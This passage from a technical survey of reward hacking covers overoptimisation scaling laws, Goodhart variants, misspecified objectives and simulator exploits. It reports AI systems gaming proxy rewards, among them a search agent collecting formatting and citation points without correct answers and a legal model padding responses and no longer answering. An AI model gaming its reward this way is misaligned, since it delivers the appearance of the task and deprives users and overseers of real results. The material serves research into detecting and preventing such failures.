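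The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For the reinforcement learning curve, the corresponding figure is about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed its predictions up to $n=60{,}000$.

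Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

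The experiment can't detect faults that the gold model shares with its proxies, or differences between the gold model's scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their formulas might fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate a proxy.

Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted their results when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold score, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run for a search agent whose reward gave separate points for searching, formatting and citing sources. With the training reward at about 0.50, the agent had learned to collect these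 points without getting the answer right, and its share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the responses relevant. For any policy trained on $M$ comparisons with a KL divergence of at most $K$, the true gain over the base policy is at most

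$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit applies because a policy can raise the average of a normal variable by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ at a divergence of $K$. The second applies because the data cover a limited number of responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The policy has no information about any others, so it can't do better than choosing the best of the relevant ones. If 1 percent of responses are relevant, the gain is at most 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 4.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit.

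Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow like $\log(pM)$. For best-of-$n$, this means increasing the number of samples roughly in proportion to $M$, the number of comparisons. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which fitted much better than $M$ or $\sqrt M$. For the smallest proxies, the results were consistent with either $\sqrt{\log M}$ or $\log M$.

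The theorem shows where gains in true reward must stop, but not that the true reward must then fall. The proxy in the proof gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward, and increasing one never lowers the other. A proxy built from limited data can therefore be optimised without limit if it lowers its estimates correctly where there is little evidence, though trained reward models often fail to do this.

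### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues explain the turning point geometrically. Each policy is a point in the polytope of occupancy measures, and each reward defines a direction in which its return rises fastest. They measure the distance between two rewards as the angle between these directions, after removing any part of a reward that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential-based shaping. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

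Suppose a robot starts each run in the kitchen or the dining room with equal probability. In the kitchen it either washes up or does nothing, and in the dining room it either polishes the table or does nothing. The proxy gives 6 for washing up and 2 for polishing. The true reward is 4 for washing up and −2 for polishing, because the polish damages the table. If the robot washes up with probability $x$ when it is in the kitchen and polishes with probability $y$ when it is in the dining room, its proxy return is $3x+y$ and its true return is $2x-y$. The possible policies $(x, y)$ form a square, and the angle between the two rewards is 45 degrees.

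A robot that starts in the middle of the square and follows the steepest increase in proxy return raises $x$ three times as fast as $y$. At first both returns rise, because the gain from washing up outweighs the damage from polishing. But $x$ soon reaches its maximum of 1. After that, the robot can raise the proxy return only by polishing more often, which lowers the true return.

| Stage | $x$ | $y$ | Proxy return | True return | True return if polishing is good |
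|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Washing up reaches its limit | 1 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

More generally, if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees, steepest ascent on the proxy from the interior of the polytope raises the true return until it meets a face. It must then follow that face, and may meet others later. The true return can fall along a face only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. For the robot, the first angle is 45 degrees and the second is 18. The second angle shrinks as the ascent continues, so the true return becomes more likely to fall.

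The last column of the table shows that this condition isn't enough to make the true return fall. It uses a different true reward, 2 for washing up and 4 for polishing, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy but on the other side. With this reward, the true return keeps rising to the end.

Karwowski and colleagues use the angle to decide when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy $R_1$. At each step, divide the gain in proxy return by the distance moved in the polytope. Training should stop before the first step for which

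$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}}-F^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

where $\lVert R_1\rVert$ is the length of the proxy after the same removal. Below this value, some true reward within the angle would fall. Measured in the robot's square, the proxy return rises by 3.16 per unit of distance at first and by 1 along the edge. For an angle of 45 degrees the cutoff is 2.24, so the robot stops at the edge. This avoids a loss of 0.33 if polishing is bad, but gives up a gain of 0.67 if polishing is good.

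They tested the rule in the grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments where 19.3 percent of their 30,400 cases had shown a fall. It prevented every fall, but stopping early lost an average of between about 10 percent of true reward in random environments and 44 percent in a grid world with a cliff. Falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and when the agent gave more weight to the future. The number of states made no clear difference. They gave the rule the correct angle, which a designer would have to estimate, and the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too small.

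### Small average errors and heavy tails

A reward model can have a low error on test data and still produce a bad policy when optimised. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) show that, for a fixed set of possible behaviours and a data distribution that covers all of them, a low enough average error guarantees low *regret*, meaning that the policy trained on the reward model is nearly as good as the best policy. But for any fixed average error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret. They also find that penalising departures from a reference policy doesn't remove the problem.

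Suppose one bad answer makes up 0.1 percent of the data and has a true reward of 0, while the best answer has a reward of 1. A reward model scores every other answer correctly but gives the bad one 1.1. Its average error is only 0.0011, yet a policy that maximises the score gives only the bad answer. An average error of $\varepsilon$ allows an error of up to $\varepsilon/p$ on an answer with probability $p$ in the data. The regret can't exceed the sum of the errors on the best answer and the chosen one, so if $p$ is the probability of the rarest answer, the regret is at most $\varepsilon/p$. If no answer in the example is rarer than the bad one, an average error below 0.0001 guarantees a regret below 0.1. A language model can produce texts with probabilities far smaller than 0.1 percent, and the average error needed for the same guarantee is then too low to achieve.

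Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty protects against such errors. They write the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and find that the protection depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a>0$, and light-tailed otherwise.

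Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart if the policy's true reward is no better than the base policy's. For example, suppose the base policy's proxy score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for $t$ of at least 1, so that it scores above 10,000 once in a hundred million answers. Another policy gives such answers once in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average proxy score is more than 10 higher, but its KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats. With a higher cutoff, the same gain can come with a smaller divergence. If the extreme scores are all due to error, the true reward doesn't improve.

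If the probability that the score exceeds $t$ is $e^{-t}$ instead, raising the average score by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats. For light-tailed proxies, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded, the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

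Independence matters a great deal here. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad answers, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to answers within one standard deviation of the average. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. Still, nearly all the highest scores come from middling answers with lucky errors. As the required score rises, the average quality of the answers that reach it tends to 1 and doesn't grow without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but a high cutoff favours the best of the middling answers.)

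Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found little to exploit. Using the best sequence for 1 percent of answers would have taken about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They therefore suggest that the falls Gao and colleagues observed probably came from errors that depend on true quality, not from heavy tails.

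The theorem shows only that a KL limit doesn't exclude the dangerous policies, not that training will find them. The chi-squared divergence, which penalises making rare outputs more likely more heavily than KL does, is about 100 for the example policy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence, a related measure, prevents unbounded proxy scores for some heavy-tailed distributions. The proof doesn't cover tails as heavy as $1/t^2$. Capping the reward also prevents unbounded scores, but Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

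### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ is the easiest method to analyse, because it changes only how many answers the proxy chooses from. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace each proxy score with its percentile $u$ among the base model's answers, from 0 to 1. The winner's percentile then has density $nu^{n-1}$. If answers at percentile $u$ have an average true reward of $r(u)$, best-of-$n$ earns

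$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

They define the *hacking threshold* as the largest value of $n$ beyond which the true reward is always lower. Every point after the peak meets this condition, so the threshold should be the smallest such value.

Let $r(u)=u-u^{16}$. True reward rises with the proxy up to about the 83rd percentile and then falls to 0 at the top. The formula gives $f(n)=n/(n+1)-n/(n+16)$, which is 0.44 for a single answer and peaks at 0.60 for $n=4$. It falls back to 0.44 at $n=16$ and to 0.13 at $n=100$.

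Khalaf and colleagues' theorem allows the true reward to rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall steadily as optimisation of the proxy increases, although they describe hacking as inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the true reward plus a constant as a simple example of an inaccurate proxy with no turning point.

The theorem also states that the curve for any bounded true reward turns at most once, which is too strong. For example, if $r(u)=u-1.2245u^4+0.5051u^{16}$, the average true reward rises until $n=2$, falls until $n=20$ and then rises again. The claim holds if $r$ itself turns at most once. If it turns more than once, a designer who finds a peak can't be sure it is the only one.

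As $n$ grows, the winners come mainly from the top percentiles, so a reward model's accuracy on typical answers matters less. For $n=100$, half of the winners come from the 0.7 percent of answers that the reward model scores highest. *Whether or Where?* (2026) concludes that the reward model's highest scores determine whether the curve turns, while its correlation with true reward affects where. The usual tests of reward models, such as how often they pick the better of two answers, can fail to show whether the curve will turn. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal test error withstand optimisation equally well, but their proxies all came from the same kind of model and data.

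One way to soften the selection is *soft best-of-$n$*, which picks an answer at random but favours those with higher scores. In an experiment by Khalaf and colleagues, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 percent of answers. Soft selection at its best setting earned about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ once $n$ reached about 50. The benefit was smaller for robots in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), where candidate actions had separate scores for safety and task success, and no single setting was best for both. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports better results from a pessimistic correction to the scores. On school mathematics problems, accuracy under ordinary best-of-$n$ rose and then fell as $n$ grew, but with the correction it kept improving.

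### Locating the peak

A hackable proxy may thus be safe to optimise up to a point, but the designer can't find that point from the proxy and the environment alone. In the robot example, both true rewards are equally far from the proxy, and training produces exactly the same sequence of policies and proxy returns. Yet training should stop at the edge for one true reward and continue for the other.

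Each method therefore needs some information about the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues' method needs a limit on the angle between the true reward and the proxy. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the best $n$ or the best setting for soft selection. This is practical when a better evaluator is available but too expensive to use on every answer, because the designer only needs to score the sample once. The sample must include enough answers from the top percentiles, where the proxy's errors matter most.

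During training, a developer can look for the peak with a separate evaluation. *EvalStop* (2026) compares stopping rules for a platform that runs many training jobs. One rule, stopping when the training loss levelled off, caught 38.3 percent of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly stopped 24.7 percent of healthy ones, because the loss levelled off at a similar stage in both. A rule that used outside evaluations wrongly stopped 1.5 percent of healthy runs, and 98.3 percent of the runs it stopped were hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead stops training when a detector finds signs of hacking. With a standard reward model, this gave better results than a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4.

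The outside evaluation is also a proxy. Choosing among a few dozen saved versions of a model optimises the evaluation far less than training on it directly, but the evaluation still can't reveal a fault it shares with the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that misjudging the limit becomes more serious as capability grows. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while limiting its capability by the right amount prevents this and still produces valuable results.

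## Misspecified objectives

Cases of reward hacking are sorted into kinds by why the proxy differs from the true reward, which the formal definitions don't cover. With a *misspecified objective*, the environment works as intended and the reward process correctly computes the function its designers wrote, but that function rewards the wrong thing. The boat in the lagoon is an example.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any proxy that ranks outputs differently from the true objective. This definition covers nearly every useful proxy, by a theorem of Skalse and colleagues. It also covers rewards from a judge that the model has fooled, so it doesn't distinguish this kind of hacking from the others.

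### Three ways to write the wrong reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, divide misspecified rewards into three classes:

- *Misweighting.* The proxy includes the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. One of their traffic proxies penalised lane changes too lightly.
- *Ontological.* The proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commute time.
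- *Scope.* The proxy measures over too small an area or period. One traffic proxy monitored speed only near the merge.

They wrote nine such proxies for four simulators: the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments already described, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward, varying the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of a hundred to ten thousand.

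| Environment | Class | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed monitored only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Misweighting | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
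| Pandemic | Ontological | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Penalty for jerky movement too small | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to hacking. The table seems to record only the effect of network size, because longer training on the Riverraid proxy for jerky movement did lower the true reward after an initial rise. The researchers also chose the proxies themselves, so this proportion is weak evidence of how often real rewards fail.

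In four cases the behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. In traffic, the self-driving car merged under small networks but parked on the ramp under larger ones. In the pandemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than small ones. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it restricted people when they could see no sign of an outbreak, and the proxy did not account for the political damage.

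Reward hacking in larger agents is therefore hard to predict from results with smaller ones, and the proxy return may not reveal it either. When the researchers let traffic agents control acceleration more finely, the proxy return stayed about the same while the true return fell. They also tested several detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, but each did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

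Most of the proxies correlated positively with the true reward, even under the trained agents' behaviour. The exception was speed in merging traffic, which correlated negatively. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation between the speed proxy and the true reward, based on commute time, under simulated human driving, so the sign of the correlation can depend on the driving behaviour.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

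The three classes describe how a reward differs from the goal, but they do not explain why optimisation makes the difference worse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart arises because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose true quality and measurement noise both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is their sum. An answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2, though the top-scoring answer still has the highest expected quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. If one answer scores 4 with a noise variance of 3 and another scores 3 with a noise variance of 0.5, their expected qualities are 1 and 2, so the lower-scoring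 answer is the better choice. Heavy-tailed noise does more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the noise has a thicker power-law tail than true quality, the score and true quality correlate negatively among the highest scores.

*Extremal* Goodhart arises when selection reaches situations where the usual relationship between the proxy and the true value no longer holds. Let the proxy be $x$ and the true value be $x-x^2/100$. For $x$ between 0 and 10, the two differ by at most 1, so a designer who had seen only values in this range might easily miss the curve. But the true value peaks at 25 when $x$ is 50, returns to 0 at 100 and reaches −200 at 200.

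*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers are longer and better. Suppose half of a model's answers are informative, with 200 words and a quality of 8, and the rest have 100 words and a quality of 4. Keeping only the long answers raises average quality from 6 to 8. Padding the short ones to 200 words leaves the average at 6.

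*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the possibly apocryphal story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. If a district has 1,000 cobras and villagers breed 500 more and kill 400 for the bounty, the authorities count 400 dead cobras, but the number alive rises to 1,100.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart describe errors that exist in the reward before anyone selects on it, while the causal and adversarial variants describe what the optimiser does. In the padding example, which is causal, length predicts quality perfectly until someone intervenes on length. An adversary can use any of the other three mechanisms.

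The distinction matters for training methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling only selects among answers the model already produces, so it can't introduce padding, whereas reinforcement learning can. The trained model needn't have its own goal or understand the flaw in the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a method only has to produce the relevant behaviour and favour it. The paper also notes that a proxy can be badly wrong about ordinary behaviour, so optimisation can do harm without producing extreme behaviour.

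### Leaving out something that matters

*The reverse Goodhart problem* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first, that maximising a proxy achieves less of the true goal than maximising the goal itself would, is a tautology. The second, that strong optimisation of a proxy eventually makes the true goal fall, does not hold for every pair of proxy and true goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which it holds for every proxy that omits part of the true goal.

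One model of misspecified objectives represents a state of the world as a list of $L$ attributes that people care about. True utility $U$ is continuous and increases with each attribute. A state is feasible if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also increases strictly with each attribute, so the attributes compete for a shared resource. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy rewards fewer than $L$ of the attributes, and a robot changes the world until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

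Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and the proxy rewards only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards these two, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls, reaching 14.1 when diversity and well-being are zero.

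By Theorem 1, if the state converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a rewarded attribute. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an AI that controls an economy and has no reason to supply fresh water or oxygen.

Reaching the floor may be harmless, but Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it isn't. For every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact, which here means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than $u$. Then for any proxy, any omitted attribute and any $u$, however low, there is a floor low enough that full optimisation brings utility down to $u$ or below. This is because even from the state in the set with the highest proxy value, the robot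 can increase that value by lowering the omitted attribute and raising a rewarded one, so it ends up outside the set. Conversely, without compactness, the guarantee fails for some proxy.

Diminishing marginal utility is, roughly, a sufficient condition. For example, a factory might have output $x$ and river cleanliness $y$, where $x+y\le 10$ and utility is $-2^{-x}-2^{-y}$, but the proxy rewards only output.

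| Output | Cleanliness | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 15 | −5 | −32 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,024 |

Each extra unit of output is worth less than the one before, while each unit of lost cleanliness does twice as much damage. With any fixed floors, utility can't fall below its value when every attribute is at its floor. The result that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as "unboundedly undesirable" is therefore unbounded only in the sense that lower floors allow greater losses.

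The shared resource matters more than diminishing returns, because it gives the robot a reason to damage what the proxy leaves out. If utility is $x+2y$, with no diminishing returns, rewarding output still does unlimited harm, but rewarding cleanliness does none. Diminishing returns therefore extend the harm to every choice of proxy. If the original utility is kept but output and cleanliness have separate limits of 10, the robot can maximize output without polluting the river, and the theorem fails even though its compactness condition still holds.

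Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that the problem comes mainly from diminishing returns, and that we would have nothing to fear if our preferences were linear. But his argument is about an agent that is unsure which of several rewards is right, and it assumes that the ideal reward is among them. A proxy that omits an attribute violates this assumption.

How far the theorem applies in practice depends on whether everything people value competes with everything the system pursues. This is plausible for money, land and attention, but the model requires every pair of attributes to compete at every level. It also requires the robot to optimise fully. Marklund and colleagues note that most past reward hacking was benign and that designers could typically fix the objective.

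Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose repeatedly changing the proxy. They show that rewarding the attributes with the highest marginal utility per unit of resource improves the outcome for a while, provided that the robot wastes nothing. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement were the right attributes to reward until all four attributes reached 5, when the designer should have turned the robot off.

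The theorem covers only proxies that ignore some attribute entirely, a limit identified in a critique by Neth. Citing that critique, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy can lead to disaster even if it omits nothing. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. People value the crash at 0 and the other settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The agent's values are the same except that it values the crash at 1.0, so it will crash the trains if it optimises strongly enough.

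More generally, in a finite world with no state that people consider perfect, a single wrong value can make a proxy catastrophic. If 9 of 100 states are perfect, it takes 10 wrong values, because the agent must misjudge every perfect state and overrate a terrible one. These results concern the worst possible error, and most single errors would do far less harm. For example, if the agent had misjudged the 0.4 setting as 0.5, it would still have chosen the best setting.

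### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The prompts told the model to end with its answer. The reward favored sounding like a lawyer by counting citations, legal jargon and words, and it ignored whether the answer was right. This is an ontological error in Pan and colleagues' terms, not a bug in the counting.

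On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50 percent (chance) to 7.2 percent, almost entirely because the model stopped giving answers. The share of responses with an answer in the required form fell from 90 to 10.9 percent, while the average response grew from 107 to 193 words. When the trained model answered, it was right 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent before training, but it gave only about 35 answers.

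Sahoo and Shenk explain the result with a proposition. They assume that a response can have the same citations, jargon and length whether or not it commits to an answer. Under this assumption, a policy that never commits earns at least as much proxy reward as any policy with the same average features, and more than a policy that sometimes gives short answers.

The proposition explains why the model stopped giving short answers, but not why its long responses left out an answer altogether. Under its assumption, a long essay that ends in "yes" gets the same reward as one that doesn't. The limit of 256 tokens per response probably explains the omission. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits within the limit, and in the second half of training the average response ran to 250 tokens. An answer at the end therefore competed with padding for space, much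 as omitted attributes compete for resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing or ran out of room. A test with a higher limit would settle this.

Their measure of the gap between the rewards is the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in true reward, after rescaling the true gain to match the proxy early in training. It ended at about 1.1, mostly because the proxy reward rose. The average true reward fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03, on a scale where a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0. The trained model could seem only slightly worse to someone who prefers silence to wrong legal advice, but someone who needs an answer would consider it useless.

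Early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50 to 33 percent, although the KL divergence from the original model was still below 0.01. The proxy was already wrong about responses close to the model's normal ones. The study used one model and one training run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models or runs. Sahoo and Shenk suggest rewarding correctness, asking for the answer first, and capping the reward for length below the token limit.

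### Missing penalties and unformed goals

Many misspecified rewards lack a penalty that seems obvious afterwards, and Pan and colleagues' classes have no clear place for such omissions. They cite a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders learned to run away endlessly because nothing penalised leaving the play area. The missing penalty is closer to a consideration with a weight of zero than to an error of scope, since the reward still applied to evasion outside the play area and its domain was, if anything, too wide. Pan and colleagues class the missing political cost in the pandemic proxy as ontological, though it could equally be an extreme case of misweighting.

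It is harder to tell whether the designer had the goal at all. One test is to imagine describing the behaviour to the designer before training. The designers of hide-and-seek would surely have said that running off the field doesn't count, so they had the goal, even if they hadn't thought to state it. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) covers such cases because it calls a reward misspecified when the resulting policy fails to meet the user's expectations. It traces some failures to false beliefs about what the agent can do. For example, a designer who assumes that hiders will stay on the field sees no need to penalise leaving it.

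The test's result is less clear for ChatGPT's goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the "nerdy" reward favoured creature words in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so the designers might well have approved of one such answer if they had seen it before training. Mentions of "goblin" rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the habit did not look especially alarming to OpenAI, which removed the reward only after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4 a few months later. A reward that scores each answer separately can't directly encode a preference about how often something happens across millions of conversations.

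We could say that the designers always had a tacit preference against repetitive language, in which case the reward was misspecified from the start. Or we could say that they formed a preference about goblins only after seeing too many. Then no true reward covered goblins during training, and if we call the behaviour a hack, we are judging it by a standard the designers adopted later.

The true reward can also depend on whose goal it represents. In Pan and colleagues' glucose experiment, the proxy is the patient's health risk and the true reward is the cost of treatment, as it matters to a patient who can't afford much insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with these roles reversed, so a policy that keeps the patient healthy at great expense is a hack in the first study but a success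 in the second.

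## Exploiting bugs in simulators and test environments

An agent can also earn unintended reward when its reward function is right but its environment is faulty. The environment responds to some action in a way the designers didn't expect, and the agent scores well only because of that response.

The virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in a physics simulator in the 1990s show how exploiting a simulator bug differs from exploiting a misspecified objective. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such experiments, which repeatedly copy and vary the highest-scoring candidates. Sims scored land creatures on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but got tall, rigid creatures that picked up speed by falling over. The simulator modeled the fall correctly, since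 a real tower also gains speed as it falls, so the fault was in the reward.

His swimming creatures exploited a different flaw. The simulator calculated motion in small steps, using an approximation whose errors could build up when something moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Rewarding swimmers for speed was reasonable, but the simulator's errors added energy that the creatures had not produced.

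In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The score favoured low mechanical stress on the aircraft and its pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, because enormous braking forces produced numbers too large for the computer to store. These numbers rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no force and therefore no stress.

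Krakovna and colleagues think such cases matter outside simulators too, because they attribute the problem to a "failure of abstraction" rather than to the bug itself. The designers of the walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground had made false assumptions about the simulator's physics. Similarly, the designers of a real traffic-control system might assume that the routing software has no security holes. People rarely make such assumptions explicitly, and more often the detail never occurs to them.

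### When two models rank policies oppositely

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formal counterpart to these cases. A *transition model* $\mathcal T$ gives the probability of each next state after each action in each state. The paper keeps the reward function fixed and compares two transition models, such as a simulator and the real world. They are *exploitable*, relative to a policy set, if it contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

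$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)>J_{\mathcal T}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi)<J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi')$$

This is the definition of a hackable pair with transition models in place of rewards. The paper calls both kinds of disagreement *value inversions*.

Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright and nothing after it falls, and it can't get up again. It can walk or slide. In the real world walking is perfectly safe, while sliding has a 1 percent chance of a fall at each step. The simulator has these two figures the wrong way round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are:

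| Policy | Return in the world | Return in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Always walk | 10 | 9.17 |
| Always slide | 9.17 | 10 |

The reward for staying upright is exactly what the designer wants, but training in the simulator produces a robot that slides.

### The gradient argument

The paper proves that exploitation is unavoidable on the same large policy sets as reward hacking, including the sets of near-optimal and near-deterministic policies. If a policy set contains an open set, any two transition models are exploitable unless they order its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Therefore, if a simulator gives equal returns to a few policies whose returns differ in the world, it also reverses the order of some other pair.

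The argument Skalse and colleagues used for rewards doesn't work here, because changing the transition model changes the occupancy measures, and return isn't linear in the transition probabilities.

The new proof instead uses the *gradient* of the return at a policy, which is the direction in which small adjustments to the action probabilities raise the return fastest. If the gradients under the two models point in different directions, some small adjustment raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other. Adjusting the policy slightly in that direction and slightly in the opposite direction then gives two policies that form an inversion.

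Reward hacking can happen even when the simulator isn't badly wrong. Suppose that each unit increase in a robot's use of long strides adds 2 to the true return and 1 to the simulated return, while each unit increase in knee bending adds 1 to the true return and 2 to the simulated return. The simulator correctly scores both changes as improvements. But a robot that trades one unit of long strides for one unit of knee bending gains 1 in simulated return and loses 1 in true return. To avoid this, the simulator would need to get the ratio between the two effects exactly right.

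The remaining possibility is that the two gradients point the same way at every policy in the open set. The paper shows that the two models must then order all policies identically, in three steps:

1. Return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. For the robot above, if it slides with probability $\theta$, the true return is $10/(1+0.09\,\theta)$. Functions of this kind are rigid, so if the gradients are parallel throughout a small region, they are parallel at every policy that gives each action a positive probability.

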